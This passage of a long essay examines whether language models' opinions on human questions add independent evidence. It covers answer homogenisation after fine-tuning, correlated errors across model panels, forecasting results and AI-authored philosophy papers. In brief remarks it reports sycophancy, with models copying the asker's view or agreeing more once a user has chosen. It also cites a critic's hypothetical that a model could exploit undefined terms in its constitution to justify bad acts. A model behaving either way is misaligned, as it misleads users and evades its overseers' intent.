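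Parikh found no such general improvement. In the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, newer models tended to choose the common answer more often than older ones. The two results are compatible because Wright and colleagues counted everything a model wrote in many long replies, while Parikh recorded its first choice. A newer model can mention more points about democracy and still choose the same one first even more often.

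### Why post-training narrows answers

Parikh also tested open models at successive stages of training. Before post-training, 23 per cent of the answers from OLMo 3.1 32B matched the most common answer among the 105 models. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 54 per cent, and later stages changed it little. Fine-tuning seems mostly to have strengthened preferences the base model already had. When Parikh compared the probabilities that the base model gave to the common answers in each category, the most common one ranked first in 68 per cent of categories. "Serendipity" is an exception, since the base model never produced it in 199 attempts, while the fine-tuned model chose it 14 per cent of the time.

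Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out more varied than the text they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the target whether it starts out too varied or not varied enough. The result depends on the model and the data.

Human ratings tend to narrow answers for another reason. Raters prefer text that the base model already finds likely, even when they choose between equally correct answers. To see why this matters, recall that training on ratings multiplies each answer's old probability p by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how much it counts. Suppose raters think all the answers to a question are equally good, but also like familiar ones a little more, so that r = α ln p. The new probability is then proportional to

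p × e^(βα ln p) = p^(1 + αβ)

This has the same form as the temperature formula, with T = 1/(1 + αβ). If β is 20 and α is 0.05, the effective temperature is 0.5. On the promise question, the shares of 55, 30 and 15 per cent become 73, 22 and 5 per cent, although no rater thought "no" was the better answer. Collecting more ratings would not help, because they would only give a more accurate measure of the raters' preference for the familiar.

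Shi and Haupt saw a similar loss of variety when they trained a Llama model to favor real philosophers' positions over the opposite ones. After training, the relationships between the model's positions on different questions were more realistic, but it gave all the philosophers the same view on 15 questions.

### Getting the range back

Users can recover some of the lost variety by rewording their requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the metaphor request on 12 topics. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. Under the best wordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that Claude could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but that increase could be due to chance.

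Asking models for something unusual may only change which answer is most common. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 per cent of the answers were durian and another 34 per cent were rambutan.

Asking for several answers at once is often more useful. If a user asks for a single answer five times, the model can give its most likely answer each time. In a list, the model generates each new answer with the earlier ones in context, so it has to give a different one. In verbalized sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks for, say, five answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities may not add much, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse.

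Asking a model for a list of views brings out common opinions better than rare ones. Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. The share of unique main arguments rose to between 45 per cent for GPT and 82 per cent for Gemini, but each model produced only about half of the distinct arguments that the human writers had made. Together, the five models produced 98 per cent of the arguments that several writers shared and 68 per cent of those that only one writer made. Someone who asks a chatbot for every view on promises to the dead will probably get the well-known ones and miss some of the rarer ones.

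Developers could also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys ways to do this, such as keeping good but rare answers in the training data and rewarding novelty as well as usefulness. Some narrowing of answers on human questions is deliberate, though. For instance, Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed about politics by default, so its political answers could stay alike even if these methods worked.

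### Opinions that match no human group

The evidence so far suggests that models agree with one another too much, but it is less clear that they agree with people. The full range of students' answers was available for 14 of Parikh's categories, and the models' most common answer matched the students' in only five of them. When asked to name a country, 66 per cent of the students said the United States. The models gave that answer only twice in 820 responses, and usually named countries such as Japan, France or Canada. Nearly all the models' most common answers were ones that some student had given, so the models were giving human answers but in different proportions.

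Models may resemble some people more than others. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people for legally reasonable amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they were more uniform and more favourable to governments and companies. They were also closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated people. Patel and colleagues regard these differences as suggestive and call for more systematic research.

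*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, found a larger mismatch when it compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 American demographic groups. The models differed from these groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The gap remained even when the researchers prompted the models to answer as members of a particular group. The models tested are now several generations old.

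In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then gave each outcome a number, its utility, so that models chose outcomes with higher numbers more often. Larger models' choices fitted such numbers better, as we would expect if their preferences were more consistent. The researchers also varied the number of lives in an outcome to work out how models weighed lives in different countries against each other. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones. Few people would endorse that, even in Japan. Different models may share such valuations. Parikh notes that a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, shows different models giving nearly identical rankings when forced to choose.

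These numbers may not describe anything as definite as values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that small changes in how questions are presented can change the values a model appears to hold. A forced choice also doesn't allow ties, so a model that treats two lives as equal still has to pick one, and it may do so because of a faint association with the word "Japan".

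A faint lean can produce an alarming exchange rate if the model pays little attention to numbers. Suppose its utility for saving N people from a country is a ln N + b, where b is slightly higher for Japan. Saving one Japanese person is then worth as much as saving N Americans when

a ln N = b_Japan − b_US

If the difference on the right is 0.23 and a is 1, N is about 1.3. If a is 0.1, N is about 10. The preference for Japan is the same in both cases. The second model just responds much less to how many people it saves, which is a fault in its reasoning but a different one from valuing Japanese lives ten times as much. (People who give to charity often make the same mistake.)

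Even if GPT-4o really had these valuations, that would not make its judgement independent. The program that put "it is false that" in front of every sentence also departed from human opinion, without judging anything. The exchange rates likewise came from choices with no reasons behind them. If asked directly, GPT-4o would presumably have said that all lives matter equally. To show independent judgement, it would have to notice that its choices conflict with that principle and revise one or the other for a reason, as Ruth did when she caught the sect's leader in a lie.

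## Whether a model's opinion counts as further evidence

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. The mistake is obvious because every copy comes off the same press. It is harder to notice when a woman asks a friend and three models, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, whether she may break a promise to someone who has died, and all four say no. Different companies built the models but trained them on much of the same writing, and the friend may have got her view from similar sources.

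The woman needs evidential independence, which is different from originality. An adviser who would have noticed a mistake can be useful even if she has no original ideas.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when one person's agreement with another is evidence. Suppose an adviser X believes a claim H, and we then learn that another adviser, Y, believes it too. Y's agreement adds something only if

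P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Y must be less likely to agree with X when X is wrong than when X is right. A follower who believes whatever a guru believes fails this condition, because he is certain to agree either way. A less obedient follower, who adopts 80 per cent of the guru's views whether they are right or wrong, fails it too. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right.

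Goldman describes two ways to meet the condition. Y might reach the belief by a separate route, for example by seeing the event herself. Or she might listen to X's reasons, look for objections X had not considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. A language model can rarely use the first way on a human question, since nearly everything it has on the subject came from people. It can use the second if it can judge people's reasons independently.

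### What an agreement is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by dividing the chance of seeing it if the claim is true by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the woman's friend is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions like this one. Her "no" has a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the woman started with even odds, she should now be 80 per cent confident that "no" is correct. If a model is also right 80 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent of the friend's, its "no" multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and her confidence rises to 94 per cent.

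Now suppose that the model copies the friend's view with probability 0.7 and otherwise judges for itself, as well as before. If "no" is correct, the chance that the model agrees is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. If "no" is wrong, it is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The ratio is 0.94/0.76, about 1.24, so the woman's confidence rises only from 80 to 83 per cent. She would need seven such models, each deciding separately whether to copy, to get as much evidence as one independent adviser would give her. (These figures are all invented.)

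The same model's disagreement would be much stronger evidence than its agreement. It can disagree only when it judges for itself, so the probability that it disagrees is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 if the friend is right and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 if she is wrong. That ratio of 4 against the friend is the same as for an independent adviser's disagreement, and it would put the woman back at even odds. So a model that mostly repeats the usual view may still deserve attention when it disagrees.

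This holds only if the departures come from judgement. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models sometimes change their verdict when they judge the same quarrel again, and a disagreement of that kind is not evidence. A sycophantic model has the further fault of copying the asker's own view.

### Ten models, fewer than two opinions

A formula from survey sampling gives the worth of a whole panel. If the errors of n advisers are equally large on average, and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ, then the average of their judgements is as precise as the average of

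n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, to take an illustrative figure, ten models are worth about 1.6 independent opinions. A thousand would be worth 1.67, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

The formula was applied to real models by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

In Kohli's study, nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges of the same ability. Asking the models to reason step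 by step raised the correlation to 0.46. By a rough estimate, panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

"Wrong" here means that a model disagreed with most of the 100 people, so a good reading that the models shared and most people missed would count as a shared error. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same models were worth only about 2.0 votes on another test with answers fixed in advance, where they picked the better of two replies.

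Other panels give similar figures. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 judges had about 2.6 effective votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) estimates that its 13 judges had at most 1.4 to 2.0, depending on the material. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful, since the *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members. Kohli's panel only matched its best member or did worse.

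Models tend to be wrong on the same questions and to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers in two large collections of multiple-choice questions. In one collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, a second model's opinion will become less useful as models become more accurate.

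Newer results are no more encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

Some of this overlap has an innocent explanation. A test's wrong answers usually differ in how tempting they are, and people would probably choose many of the same ones. Sometimes the models' shared answer is marked wrong but is actually right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer that the test marked incorrect, and attributes some of the agreement to flaws in the test.

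All these figures measure how much a second model adds to a first. Someone who has already heard what people think needs to know how closely models' errors match people's, and there is less evidence about that. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jeddi and others that more accurate models make forecasts closer to those of human crowds. This may not be a sign of copying, since any two forecasters who get better at predicting the same events will make more similar forecasts. Testing whether a model's forecasts can correct people's would be more informative.

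### When separate mistakes cancel

A model can sometimes do better than any of the people it was trained to imitate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes outplay every player whose games it had learned from. They proved that sampling at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely moves more often, can have this effect.

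Suppose, for example, that 40 per cent of players find the best move in a certain position, and the rest make a dozen different mistakes, each rare. A model that has learned these frequencies and always picks the most likely move in effect takes a vote among the players, so it will play the best move every time. No single player needs to be that reliable, because the mistakes are split among many moves, none as common as the best one.

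But if 60 per cent of the players fall into the same trap, a model at low temperature will fall into it every time, because it picks the most common move, and so it will do worse than the average player. Low temperature removes errors that people make separately but strengthens errors that most people share.

On human questions, shared errors are often the ones we most want an adviser to catch. The vintage model talkie objected to interracial marriage, repeating a prejudice that was widespread among the people who wrote its training text. Averaging those writers' views more carefully would not have removed it, though a model could still notice such an error by weighing their arguments. Averaging is more promising for errors that differ from person to person and so can cancel out, such as the bias each side has when it describes its own quarrel.

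### Forecasts that later get answers

Forecasting is the best test of models' judgement about human affairs. To predict whether a government will fall, a forecaster has to weigh patchy evidence and guess at people's motives. Nobody knows the answer yet, so a model can't have copied it from its training data, and a few months later everyone can see who was right.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular Cup open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) lists a bot in first place and people in second and third as of 20 August 2026. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems finished in the top two places in September. No AI had won the Cup before. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and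 political questions.

The winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as skilled, so a comparison between fixed teams is more informative. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce, compared with 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, so the best individual people still have an edge.

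Equal accuracy doesn't show that the bots' errors are independent of people's. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots in the spring 2026 round, which rules out direct copying. The results also suggest that the two teams often disagreed, since identical forecasts would have tied on every question. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly equal.

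Bots can still follow people, especially through prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. On some of the benchmark's questions, forecasters receive the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had reliably improved on that price by 11 August. The superforecasters had not either, so this does not make the models worse than people, but similar scores on those questions could come from following the same price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a related objection: an AI system anchored to markets will change its forecast when the price moves, even if the market is overreacting. Good Judgment sells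 human forecasts, but if it is right, such a system is close to being one of Goldman's followers.

### Combining people and models

If adding a model's forecasts to people's makes them more accurate, the model must be correcting some of their errors. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, set out exactly when this happens. Let g be the existing forecast, f the model's forecast, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A combined forecast moves some fraction λ of the way from g to f:

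g + λ(f − g)

With the best choice of λ, the average squared error falls by

(E[(f − g)(g − y)])² / E[(f − g)²]

where E means the average over many questions. The top line is zero if the model's disagreements with the existing forecast have nothing to do with that forecast's mistakes. If the model tends to go lower where people were too confident and higher where they were not confident enough, the combination improves on both, even when the model is much less accurate than people. This is a version of Goldman's condition that researchers can measure.

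Tiwari and colleagues tested four open models, without web search, on 4,974 forecasting questions. They compared the models with existing forecasts, which came from prediction markets, crowds of forecasters and, for about a tenth of the questions, statistical methods. The best model's average squared error was 25 per cent higher than that of the existing forecasts, but adding the models' forecasts to the existing ones reduced their error by 3.35 per cent. The models received less weight in markets with more traders and in larger crowds, perhaps because those forecasts had less error left to correct.

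Adding a model's forecast helped about half as much when the model was shown the existing forecast first. Anyone who wants a second opinion from a chatbot should therefore ask for it before giving their own view, and the same seems true for a question about a promise.

The events had already happened when the models made these forecasts, so some outcomes may have been in their training data. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was nearly as large but could have been due to chance. A stronger system gave similar results in its developers' own report, *AIA Forecaster* (2025). On busy markets, the market price was more accurate than the system, but a combination that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. On another benchmark, where the system was more accurate than the market, adding the market price to its forecasts did not improve them.

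*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no such benefit in a tournament about business ventures. Combining the best human judge with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave less accurate predictions than Gemini alone. But the study used simple rules to combine them, and such rules can fail to improve on the better forecaster even when the two make independent errors. Suppose two forecasters have independent, unbiased errors, with average squared errors of 1 and 4. A plain average of their forecasts has an average squared error of 1.25, worse than the better forecaster's alone. Giving the better one 80 per cent of the weight reduces it to 0.8. Much the same problem explains Wilson's finding that a team of all 274 bots did far worse than a team of the best ten.

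On balance, the evidence suggests that models' errors about world events are partly independent of people's, and that a model can improve a good human forecast by a few per cent. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how well this success will extend to less common questions, such as what would happen to the stock market *if* a certain party won. Many human questions depend partly on forecasts of that kind. Someone deciding whether to support a new law needs to know what it would do, and a model's prediction may well be useful evidence about that, whether or not its opinion of the law is.

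### When no answer ever arrives

Every figure in these studies depends on knowing the right answer. Without it, researchers can measure how often a model agrees with people or with other models, but not how often it is right or whether its mistakes are independent of theirs.

The rate at which two models agree does not show whether the second model's opinion adds evidence to the first's. Suppose they agree on 80 per cent of a long list of yes-or-no moral questions. This could happen if each is right about 89 per cent of the time and they make their mistakes independently. The second model's agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of about 8 in favour of the shared answer. The same rate could also occur if each is right half the time, and the second copies the first's answer on 60 per cent of the questions and guesses the rest. The ratio would then be exactly 1, so their agreement would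 be no evidence that the answer is right.

Statisticians can estimate the accuracy of three or more judges from their pattern of agreement, without an answer key. However, the standard method assumes that the judges make their errors independently, and it is doubtful that language models do. When Kohli applied the method to the nine models that compared sentences, the resulting verdicts were right 70.7 per cent of the time, against 72.0 per cent for a simple majority vote.

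The difficulty applies to human advisers too. Goldman considers an extreme view on which scientists form their beliefs entirely by negotiating with each other and never in response to the facts. On that view, no scientist's agreement could meet his condition. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts, or that moral beliefs don't respond to them, should say the same about agreement on moral questions. The friend's "no" would then be no better evidence of a moral truth than the model's.

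Researchers can still test part of the route that goes through other people's reasons. They could show a model two versions of a moral argument with the same conclusion, one valid and the other with a hidden logical error. If the model accepted the valid version 90 per cent of the time and the faulty one 30 per cent (these figures are also invented), its acceptance would be evidence that the argument is valid, with a likelihood ratio of 3. This would show that the model does more than reflect whatever it reads, though not that the argument's premises are true.

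The experimental evidence is mixed. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested responded to ethically relevant details, but those that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested also responded to a report of what most people thought. To that extent, they were repeating a verdict they had just been given, and a user who heard it from several of them would have little more evidence than the original report provided.

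## Original work in philosophy and ethics

A model that can tell a good moral argument from a bad one may still be unable to produce a good original one. In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published the best-known attempt so far, an article that the editors knew was written mostly by Claude. The named author is Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and the article mentions Claude only in its acknowledgements.

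In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein says he wrote with Claude much as "a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student" in certain disciplines. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts. Claude did the rest, including the remaining arguments and most of the writing.

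This is good evidence that a current model, closely supervised by an expert, can do much of the work of writing a professional philosophy paper. It is weaker evidence than an ordinary acceptance, because the journal had other reasons to publish. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, reports that the editor hoped the article would raise questions about how journals should treat such work. The paper is also only one success, and the published version doesn't show how good Claude's drafts were before Goldstein corrected them.

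The case leaves open whether Claude could have had the idea. Gowers proposed judging the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and the same approach helps here. Suppose a philosopher could defend a million theses on some topic, and only one would make a publishable article. Naming that thesis gives a hint of about 20 bits, because 2^20 is about a million. Each decision to approve or reject a draft adds at most one more bit. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody can count theses. In the unit distance case, by contrast, the model itself chose to look for a counterexample when nearly all the experts believed the conjecture.

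Writing the article also doesn't show that Claude held the view it defended. A model told to argue for a thesis will usually do so, and Parikh found that most models agree more with a choice once the user claims to have settled on it. A more informative experiment would have philosophers write articles from theses proposed by either models or colleagues, without knowing which. Si and colleagues did much the same with research ideas in computer science, and the models' ideas lost their early lead once people had tried them.

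The journal banned AI-authored content later in August. In Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, the associate editor Seth Lazar explains that journals identify talented researchers as well as spread new knowledge, and that there are few other ways to identify them. This reason has little to do with the article's quality. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reports that *Ethics*, another leading journal, treats AI-generated objections as something an author can plagiarise. Its editors evidently regard a list of such objections as intellectual work that the author should not take credit for, even though no other person wrote it.

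Such rules are hard to enforce. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12 per cent of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure depends on the detection software and the threshold he sets. The estimate concerns the wording of papers, so it doesn't measure how many of the ideas came from a model.

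### Whether it matters who wrote an argument

In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argued that journals should reject AI-written papers even if we care only about finding good arguments. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes the argument at length. Readers have limited time and can't check every detail, so they need some evidence that a paper is worth the effort before they read it closely. Schwitzgebel thinks an expert's authorship provides that evidence because experts "think differently and better than LLMs". An expert who chooses each word responds to many features of the subject, including some the expert could not list. Someone who reads and approves a model's draft is likely to let an approximate word stand.

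Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. Schwitzgebel's own argument is about what a reader should expect before checking. In mathematics, Lean can make such expectations unnecessary, because a reader who distrusts Claude can still trust Lean's check of a proof. Philosophers have to check arguments themselves, and a hard passage may take an afternoon. One commenter, who had asked Claude to continue some half-written papers, reported having no confidence that its difficult passages made sense at all. With human authors, the commenter had assumed that the effort would be worth it.

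Another commenter, the philosopher Dale Miller, replied that publication in a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. A commenter called Grumpy Logician objected that published papers vary a lot, even in top journals, so it still helps to know who wrote one. Who is right depends on how well referees reject weak papers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 per cent of experts' papers and 5 per cent of models' papers deserve close attention, and that a journal accepts half of the deserving papers from either source.

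| Chance that a paper deserves close attention | Expert's paper | Model's paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before refereeing | 20% | 5% |
| Accepted by a journal that lets through 2% of undeserving papers | 86% | 57% |
| Accepted by a journal that lets through 0.1% of undeserving papers | 99% | 96% |

Miller's reply works for the very strict journal, but at the more lenient one the author's identity still matters a good deal. The figures also depend on what people submit. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research, but acknowledges that journals already receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality. If only 1 per cent of models' papers deserved attention, one accepted by the more lenient journal would have a 20 per cent chance of being worth reading. Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore more useful to an editor assessing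 submissions than to a reader of the published journal.

The premise that experts think "differently and better" than models combines two claims. If experts think better, we should usually read them first. But if models think differently, they may notice mistakes that experts share, which is a reason to read some of what models write even if it is worse on average. A commenter named Matt doubted that experts think better, at least compared with the newest models. That claim compares the average quality of two groups at one time, and it could become false without any change in how models learn.

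### What people's ratings measure

Ordinary people often rate moral reasoning by models above moral reasoning by other people. Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without identifying the sources. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one of each pair, participants identified the computer's evaluation more often than chance would predict. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because GPT-4's evaluations seemed better.

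In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

These results show that people like the models' moral writing, not that they find it original. Raters have no answer key, so when they call advice correct, they largely mean they agree with it. A model that skilfully expresses what most readers already believe should score very well, while a new moral view may score badly at first. English readers in 1785 would probably have given Bentham's essay on sex between men low marks for morality and correctness, and few would have called him trustworthy.

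Experts' judgements are similarly limited when the task is imitation. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, then asked people to pick Dennett's answer from five, four of them written by the model. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. That is impressive for a 2020 model, but the model succeeded by sounding like Dennett. The experts would have found it easier to reject a view that Dennett had never considered.

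*The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (Noichl, 2024) describes more direct, though informal, tests of originality, in which several of that year's models debated philosophical questions with each other. Noichl found the debates "extremely stereotypical", full of stale commonplaces and without any new patterns of argument. The models also struggled to apply a familiar form of argument to an unfamiliar subject, which is a large part of what philosophers do. These models all predate the reasoning models that later solved open problems in mathematics, so the results are a poor guide to what Claude could do in 2026.

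Philosophers' standards may also be changing. In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026), Weinberg reports on a study by Yibo Meng and colleagues, who interviewed 16 philosophy scholars over three years and had them assess philosophical answers without knowing who or what had written them. As the scholars grew more familiar with AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence but drew sharper limits around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have been prejudiced, tightening their criteria each time a model met them. They might equally have learned something from the models' answers, as a teacher who reads hundreds of competent essays may get better at saying what they lack. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask the scholars to write down their criteria in advance, then apply them to new answers from people and models.

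When asked what matters and told to reason impartially and from evidence, chatbots often answer that suffering, wellbeing and consciousness do. A bare "Does anything matter?" is more likely to bring reflections on making your own meaning in an indifferent universe. The two requests differ in substance, so the change in answer isn't necessarily a fault. But words like "impartially" already favour moral theories that count everyone's wellbeing equally, and nearly all of these give suffering some weight. We would therefore expect the first answer whether a model reasoned about the question or summarised the philosophy in its training text. The same ambiguity affects the finding that models agree on philosophical questions much more than philosophers do.

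### Success without a verifier

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a large and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Philosophy is open-ended, and models may do worse at it because developers have no reliable reward to train them with, or they may do good philosophy that people can't reliably recognise. *TASTE* found that most models did little better than chance at predicting which research proposals experts preferred, which fits either explanation.

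Goldstein's stated aim is to discover "new, important truths", and on that view it shouldn't matter where they come from. Dan Kaufman rejects this view in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*. He argues that philosophers have disagreed about every significant question for millennia and will never produce a "pile of truths". He thinks philosophy is more like literature, in which the author's outlook and voice are part of the work. Lazar also regards progress as more than accumulating true claims. In Weinberg's *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026), Lazar describes a world where AI systems "can one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper".

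One commenter replied to Kaufman that philosophy's record looks hopeless because questions stop counting as philosophy once they are solved. Whether matter consists of atoms was once a philosophical question, and physicists answered it. The same commenter counts the rejection of slavery as lasting moral progress, although another warned that moral agreement can reverse. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero's reply is more useful for judging models. It argues that philosophers may not know which theory of mind is true, but they know a lot about which arguments fail and why. Much of this work consists of trying one objection after another, or adjusting a theory and seeing which problems the new version avoids. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at it because it is difficult mainly due to the number of combinations.

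If that is right, work in philosophy can be partly checked. People who disagree about a conclusion can still agree that an argument for it contains a contradiction, or that a counterexample works. For example, a model could make an original contribution by finding a flaw in the usual argument for keeping promises to the dead, and people could confirm the flaw without deciding whether we should keep those promises.

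*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system designed along these lines. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros have built a working prototype, which so far covers philosophical questions about AI research. It coordinates AI tasks that look up sources, develop arguments and examine objections. For each argument, it records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, which can also face objections. It uses Lean to check arguments that have been formalized. Suppose the record included the argument that promises to the dead weaken with time because the dead can't release anyone from them. If someone showed that an heir can release someone from a promise on a dead person's behalf, a user could find every conclusion that relied on the faulty premise.

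Such a record would make mistakes easier to trace, though Lean can't check whether an heir has that authority. Clay and Ontiveros also want to offer philosophical judgement in time to inform decisions, which leaves less time for the slow criticism that usually exposes a bad premise.

In *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2026), Loi gives a reason to doubt that we can judge moral arguments by their text alone. Asking whether an argument is sound seems to be enough if ethics aims at truth, but philosophers disagree about whether it does. Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts, and Loi thinks that on this view it matters how someone forms and tests a commitment. A tradition that runs from Socrates through Kierkegaard and Nietzsche treats philosophy as work on oneself, which nobody can do for someone else. Loi therefore wants people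 who use AI in ethics to document how they used it, so that philosophers of each kind can judge the result by their own standards. Models drafted the paper under Loi's direction, and Loi published the record of that process.

Documentation would have answered several questions about Goldstein's article, such as which arguments were Claude's. The case against judging the text is less convincing, because people who disagree about what ethics is still agree on a lot. An expressivist has reason to give up a set of conflicting attitudes, and even Kierkegaard would not want an argument to rest on a false report of what someone did. Loi accepts that some ethical arguments don't need information about how they were made. A woman who reads a model's argument about her promise can still do the personal part herself, by deciding whether she can live by it.

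The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether AI systems can do philosophy in ways that people would endorse on reflection. This standard avoids having to settle what moral truth is, and it allows a model to disagree with what people think now. But we can only observe what people endorse after a particular conversation, not after ideal reflection, and they may endorse a view because the model is eloquent or flatters them.

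In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that if Claude comes to see further than people do, it will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see further too. A model whose moral view is better than ours therefore has to give us reasons we can assess, not simply act on that view. A critic in *Claude's Constitution, and AI News for Philosophers* points out that the constitution leaves terms such as "wellbeing" and "fairness" undefined, so if Claude wanted to do something bad, it could choose an implausible meaning that permitted it. This vagueness also makes originality harder to judge, because someone who calls a broken promise "fair" may have discovered something about promises or may only be using the word in a new way.

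### A standard for an original contribution

We could reasonably call a model's answer to a human question an original contribution if nobody can find it in earlier writing, it holds up under objections, and competent people take it up because of its reasons. They don't all have to agree with it. In 1971, when much of the debate about abortion concerned whether a fetus is a person, Judith Jarvis Thomson granted for the sake of argument that it is. She asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Most people think they may disconnect themselves, which suggests that a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body. Philosophers still disagree about abortion, but those who reject Thomson's conclusion have had to explain what is wrong with her argument.

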